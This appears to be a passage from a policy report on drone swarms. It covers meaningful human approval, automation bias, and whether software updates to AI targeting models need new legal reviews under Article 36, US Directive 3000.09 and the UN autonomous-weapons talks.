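The first argument for using fewer operators is a shortage of people. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that commanders can't spare a soldier to fly each drone, as Ukrainian units do. Developers add that software can do the tedious parts better. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator from Scout AI that assigns tasks in natural language, redirects vehicles when one of them finds something, and enforces limits on timing and on who may authorise what, while a human supervises the mission throughout. On this view, one supervisor who can see the whole mission has more control than forty pilots who each watch one strip of ground through a failing video link.

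This point has some merit. Hand-flying gives a pilot control over the drone's movements, but jamming can end that control at any moment, and forty pilots will not agree on what they have searched. A person who has fewer decisions to make, each better prepared, may well make them more carefully. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the challenge opened, accepted a demanding standard in DIU's announcement. He called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that this person must always understand what the system is doing and why.

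Critics doubt that a person who approves actions at the software's pace can meet that standard. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a Dutch study of drone swarms in disaster response and military use, Longo (2026) argues that having a human in the loop is not enough. People must be able to understand what a system does, contest it and answer for it during design, use and later review. Otherwise operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical chance to interrupt or disagree. They see only what the software has already filtered, scored and ranked. Blame then tends to fall on whoever was nearest. Longo calls this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

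The Navy's June accident fits this description fairly well. The dock operator made a mistake, and L3Harris pointed out that the operator was not its employee. But the boat's designers had also left it possible for one stray message to release the boat while it was under tow.

Longo also discusses interfaces that estimate an operator's mental load, for example from brain signals, and hand more tasks to the software when the load is high. This could prevent the overload measured at OFFSET, but it would also reduce the person's part in the mission at the busiest moments, when errors are likely to matter most. At the least, the software should take over only tasks that the operator has agreed to beforehand.

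Longo's study is a review of existing literature and mostly concerns civil emergencies, so it does not measure how often approval is empty. Borghoff and colleagues summarise some experimental evidence. One study, by Hermanns and Teubner, found that people under time pressure rely more on rules of thumb and get worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially when the task is complex. In another, AI assistance brought the estimates of military intelligence analysts who were short of time closer to those of experts, but it helped less when the information was ambiguous. Neither study involved approving a swarm's actions, but together they suggest that fast approval works reasonably well when the picture is clear and badly when it is ambiguous, as with grain trailers under tarpaulins.

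People can measure whether approval is only a formality in a particular unit. If weekly sampling shows that about a third of the model's alerts are right, a careful reviewer should reject about two thirds. A reviewer who approves 130 of 145 alerts when only 45 were right has wrongly approved at least 85. Another check is to slip known false alerts into the stream, as airports do with images of forbidden objects on baggage scanners, and count how many the reviewer catches. A unit could easily do this during exercises.

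The results of such a check apply only to one version of the software. If an update makes the model err in different ways, or twice as often, the reviewer's job changes, and an approval rate that seemed reasonable before may be far too high. The person who approves a swarm's actions therefore needs some say over its updates. They should know which version the drones are running, see what changed, and be able to keep the old version for the next mission if there has been no time to practise with the new one. Some updates fix a dangerous fault and can't wait, so a headquarters would need the right to overrule a refusal, but the reviewer should still hear about the change before the drones take off.

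## When an updated weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state must do this before its troops use the weapon. The article does not set a procedure or require states to publish the results.

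More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and India have not, but the US has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The ICRC argues that every state has a duty to review its weapons, because a state cannot obey the law without knowing whether its weapons comply. Some lawyers disagree. Only a minority of the protocol's members have made a regular review procedure public.

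Reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can direct it at a particular military target. They can leave the choice of target to the soldier when the weapon is a rifle, but not when it is a drone whose recognition model helps make that choice. In a 2023 article on weapon reviews, Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders favour a functional approach, in which reviewers must examine how well a weapon performs any task that the law regulates, such as telling soldiers from civilians.

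### Why an update can reopen the question

The argument for reviewing updates has three premises:

1. Reviewers decide whether a weapon is lawful partly from evidence about how it behaves in its intended use.
2. An update can change that behaviour.
3. If the change is large enough to affect the reviewers' decision, the old evidence no longer supports it.

Some updates need a new legal review. Suppose tests showed that a drone's model labelled 2 in 1,000 tractors as military vehicles, and lawyers approved the drone for use over farmland. After retraining, the model finds more trucks in snow but labels 40 in 1,000 tractors as military vehicles. The lawyers might still approve the drone for a narrower area, but they cannot base that approval on the old test results.

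The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews counts a modified weapon as "new" under Article 36 if the modification alters its function or if the weapon had already passed a review. Under the guide, a drone can therefore be new even if it keeps the same airframe and name. The guide is not binding, and a government could object that such a drone is not new. Read literally, the guide would also cover an update that only adds a new map.

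Commanders must take precautions in every attack, but this duty does not replace a legal review, because a commander can only allow for errors she knows about. If nobody tells her that the model has started to confuse tractors with military vehicles, she may in good faith choose an area full of tractors for the attack.

### Five updates and where to draw the line

Reviewing every update would stop most of them, though it would be safe in theory. Even the Pentagon's accelerated legal reviews for counter-drone weapons, described below, can take about ten days. At that pace, a force that updated its software weekly would have the next version ready before the review of the last one was finished.

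A force could instead ask whether the update changes the weapon's function, as in part of the ICRC's guide. It could ask whether the weapon now differs substantially from what officials approved, which is the American test for repeating a senior review. Or it could set measured limits on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, and require a review when a new version exceeds them. Applied to five updates, these tests give different answers:

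| Update | Change of function | Substantial difference from the approved weapon | Measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New map | No review | Review if the new area is a different kind of place, such as a town | Review if the area exceeds a limit, for example on the number of civilians |
| Lower confidence threshold | No review | Probably no review, since the algorithm and targets are the same | Review if there are too many false alarms |
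| New class of target | Review | Review if the class is outside the approved set | Review, because no limit exists for it yet |
| New coordination code | Usually no review | Review if the algorithm is substantially different | Review if the whole group fails its tests |
| Model that goes on learning | Unclear, because there is no single new version | Unclear for the same reason | Nobody can test each version before use |

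The lower threshold shows most clearly why the function test is too weak. Suppose a drone views 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags 16 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about a quarter of its alerts are wrong. At 0.6, it flags 19 military vehicles and 60 civilian ones, so about three quarters are wrong. The drone's function and model are the same at both thresholds. If a person checks each alert, the change mainly adds to that person's work, though hurried checking may let some errors through. If the drone attacks without further approval, the lower threshold changes who is likely to be attacked. The same change in a setting can therefore need a legal review on one drone and not on another.

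A map update may need a new legal review, depending on what it changes. Replacing a map of an empty range with one of a town changes the conditions that the reviewers assumed. Adding a no-go zone around a hospital reduces the danger, so requiring lawyers to approve it first would be counterproductive.

New coordination code can change how many drones go to one place, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't change what any drone recognises. If the code wrongly treats a silent drone as lost and sends a replacement, two drones may attack where the commander had weighed the likely harm from one. Reviewers therefore need evidence about how the group behaves, which tests of a single drone won't provide.

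An update that adds a new class of target is the clearest case for a new legal review, although "class" can be ambiguous. Adding another model of armoured vehicle may need little more than new test results. If the update adds people as targets, it raises legal problems that did not arise for vehicles, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or wounded.

A model that keeps learning has no release date on which a review could take place. Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad found in a 2023 article that learning on the battlefield greatly complicates legal reviews. The ICRC goes further, warning that such learning could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. A state could try to review the learning process instead of each version, but it would need strong evidence that the process cannot lead to unlawful behaviour, and nobody has a general way to provide that evidence for large neural networks.

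### Approving a range of changes in advance

Lawyers can avoid repeated reviews by approving a range of changes together with the tests that each new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical software. A manufacturer can describe its planned changes and how it will check them, then make those changes without a new application.

For a drone, the lawyers might require that the model label fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military. Engineers could release any version that made no such mistake on 3,000 independent pictures, which by the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the limit holds. A version with twice the permitted error rate would pass with a probability of

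0.998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0025

or about once in 400 attempts. If a force tried a version this bad every week for a year, however, the chance that at least one passed would be about 12 percent. Engineers would also need fresh pictures, because repeatedly choosing versions that do well on the same pictures makes the test less meaningful.

The limit on the error rate has to be fixed, because if each week's version could be 5 percent worse than the last, the rate could grow almost thirteenfold in a year without any single update looking large.

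In a 2017 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen pointed out that reviewers of autonomous weapons depend heavily on test results, which are hard to obtain. This weakens the case for approval in advance, because the limits are only as reliable as the tests. For example, a model can pass a test on 3,000 pictures of roads and still fail in a crowded market.

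Another objection is that the law does not set an acceptable rate of mistaking civilians for soldiers, so passing a test cannot make a particular attack lawful. A government could also write a range so wide that no update falls outside it, and since most reviews are secret, outsiders would not find out.

Approving updates in advance still seems reasonable when a model is retrained on familiar types of vehicle, where engineers can measure the errors that matter. It is poorly suited to new classes of target. For a model that learns in use, advance approval might work, but only if a separate program that does not learn enforces the limits. Such a program can keep a drone inside an area but can't tell a civilian from a soldier.

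### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but does not specify how large the modification must be. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision do not need this approval.

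An approved weapon needs the senior approvals again if a change takes it outside the scope of the earlier decision. Officials have to check whether its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by that decision. The earlier decision therefore already works somewhat like a pre-approved range of changes. But the directive does not define a "substantial" difference, and a service or agency has to ask before the directive's working group will advise on whether a weapon needs approval.

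The testing rules are broader and apply to any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests. Each change must undergo appropriate testing to check that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. Testers must also identify any new operating states, meaning conditions the system can be in. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

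An update that let a drone go from searching to attacking without waiting for approval would change the steps the drone follows. Retraining, however, might change only which objects trigger the next step. A test plan built around operating states could miss that change, so testers would have to rely on the directive's broader instruction to identify "other relevant changes".

The directive requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It does not treat frequent updates as a problem in themselves, and it has no separate rule for weapons that learn in use. If each adjustment such a weapon makes counts as a change, the ordinary testing rule would apply to every adjustment, and no test office could test them all during a flight.

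The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so the swarm that searched the farmland would not need a review under it, even if other units used its map to choose targets. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, do not need the senior approvals either. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its abilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. An update that removed that decision could move the drone into the stricter category without changing its recognition model. The directive forbids commanders to make such a modification without approval.

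In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate requirement for a legal review of modifications.

### The 2026 revision and the worry about swarms

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules, although the Pentagon may have changed some of them internally.

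The Defense One opinion article makes the clearest claim that the directive cannot govern swarms. It reports growing anxiety in Congress that the policy is "completely unequipped" for thousands of autonomous systems, since no one could approve all their actions, but it doesn't name a lawmaker who holds this view. The argument also overstates what the directive requires, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean that a person must approve every action. The directive also requires tests to include an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour.

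The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon raises a more specific problem for swarms. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. Just Security says it is unclear whether the drones could search for individual tanks and still be attacking the group that a person selected. It also calls the directive vague about broad classes of target, but the glossary makes clear that a particular model of tank does not count as a specific group. The scattered formation remains a hard case, and new coordination code that let drones search more widely after losing the group could change whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous.

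In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed almost the opposite worry to the one in Defense One. He treated the existing directive as an important protection and feared that a rushed revision would shorten testing, weaken human judgement and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill, which had not reached the floor when the article was written in June, would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to relax, but also slower to change if the tests proved unsuitable.

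A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how the Pentagon may handle repeated reviews. It covers only weapons and other equipment for use against drones. Services must not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that offices must use earlier approvals and test results from other parts of the government to speed up their own. (Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

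Reusing results makes sense when the software is the same. But someone has to decide whether an update is a material change, and an office that must explain every refusal has a reason to decide that it isn't. The Pentagon also needs to know how its systems behave once they are in use. In October, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if no one monitors a weapon, the lawyers responsible for it are unlikely to learn that it has changed.

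### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

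The group's definition covers systems "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results while no human operator intervenes. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, because a system designed only to destroy objects can also kill people, for example with falling debris. The word "capable" matters for updates too. A drone with the necessary software installed but switched off might already meet the definition, whereas the American category of semi-autonomous weapons gives more weight to intended use. If "capable" instead refers only to what the drone can do in its current configuration, changing a setting could bring it under the rules.

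The experts' 2019 guiding principles restate Article 36's duty to review new weapons in almost the same words, so they don't settle which modifications make a weapon new. The experts' 2023 report listed limits that states should apply when necessary, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. On a drone, many of these limits are settings that a field update can tighten or remove. The limits would protect people much better if a unit needed a new approval to loosen them.

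The effects-based ban in the experts' draft would cover a weapon that kept learning if the learning prevented users from anticipating and limiting what the weapon does. China's 2022 proposal instead listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations, and the lack of any way to stop it once it had started. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a state could avoid the ban by adding a stop command, even if the weapon's learning remained unpredictable.

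The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the morning of 21 November without a mandate for a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and they could still recommend a binding protocol. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for negotiations on a binding protocol within one year.

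Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a few states can block a measure that most support. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. According to LB.ua, Ukraine, which develops and uses autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. The ICRC regretted the result of the talks and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

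The new mandate does not require states to review their software updates. By the time the experts finish in 2028, a force that updates weekly will have released about a hundred more versions. For now, any requirement to review updates has to come from Article 36 or national rules.

### Models from allies and updates from companies

A country that flies drones using a model trained by another country is responsible for what its armed forces do. The supplier may share responsibility if it knowingly helps with an unlawful act. Both rules come from the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which were not written for AI but apply to it reasonably well. A supplier that hides its model's known tendency to label ambulances as military vehicles is in a much worse legal position than one whose model fails in weather the supplier had warned about.

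The receiving country must also make its own legal assessment, because it is acquiring or adopting the model. The ICRC's guide advises buyers not to rely only on the seller's conclusion. In AUKUS, Britain and Australia have this duty under Article 36, while the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy. If the three countries exchange models during a mission, as they did in their trials, reviewers will not have time to start from scratch. The countries would need to agree beforehand on labels, tests and permitted uses, and each would have to be free to refuse a model.

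A reviewer can examine a foreign model's results without access to its training data, but finding the cause of an error is harder. A British reviewer could use British pictures to test a model trained on Ukraine's platform, but might not be able to check whether the original labels were wrong without access to the training footage. The reviewer should at least receive the model's test results, a list of its known failures and a description of the conditions in which the footage was recorded.

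If a company pushes an update straight to a drone, the armed force may not know that anything has changed. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is sensible, but it again depends on what "materially" means, and government approval is not the same as a legal review.

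The memorandum also aims to stop companies from disabling such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which protects troops from losing their software during a mission. But if a company discovers that its latest model mistakes tractors for military vehicles, it may need an official's approval before withdrawing the update. Contracts should therefore require immediate warnings about dangerous faults and name someone who can order a return to the old version at any hour.

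If an unapproved update causes an unlawful attack, the state cannot avoid responsibility for its forces by blaming the company, though it may be able to sue the company. Holding a person criminally responsible is harder. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a careless engineer may have neither. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates that she knew or should have known about, but she may have had no warning if the update was hidden from her. The victims could then have a valid claim against the state even if no one is guilty of a crime.

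Good records at least make it possible to establish who knew what. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon software rule that took effect on 8 September requires human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rule also requires records of the models, versions and important datasets used to generate or test software. For an armed drone, the record should also include which legal review covers the installed version, who decided that the update did not need a new one, and why. Without this information, an investigator who knows which model was on the drone may still be unable to tell who decided it was lawful to use.
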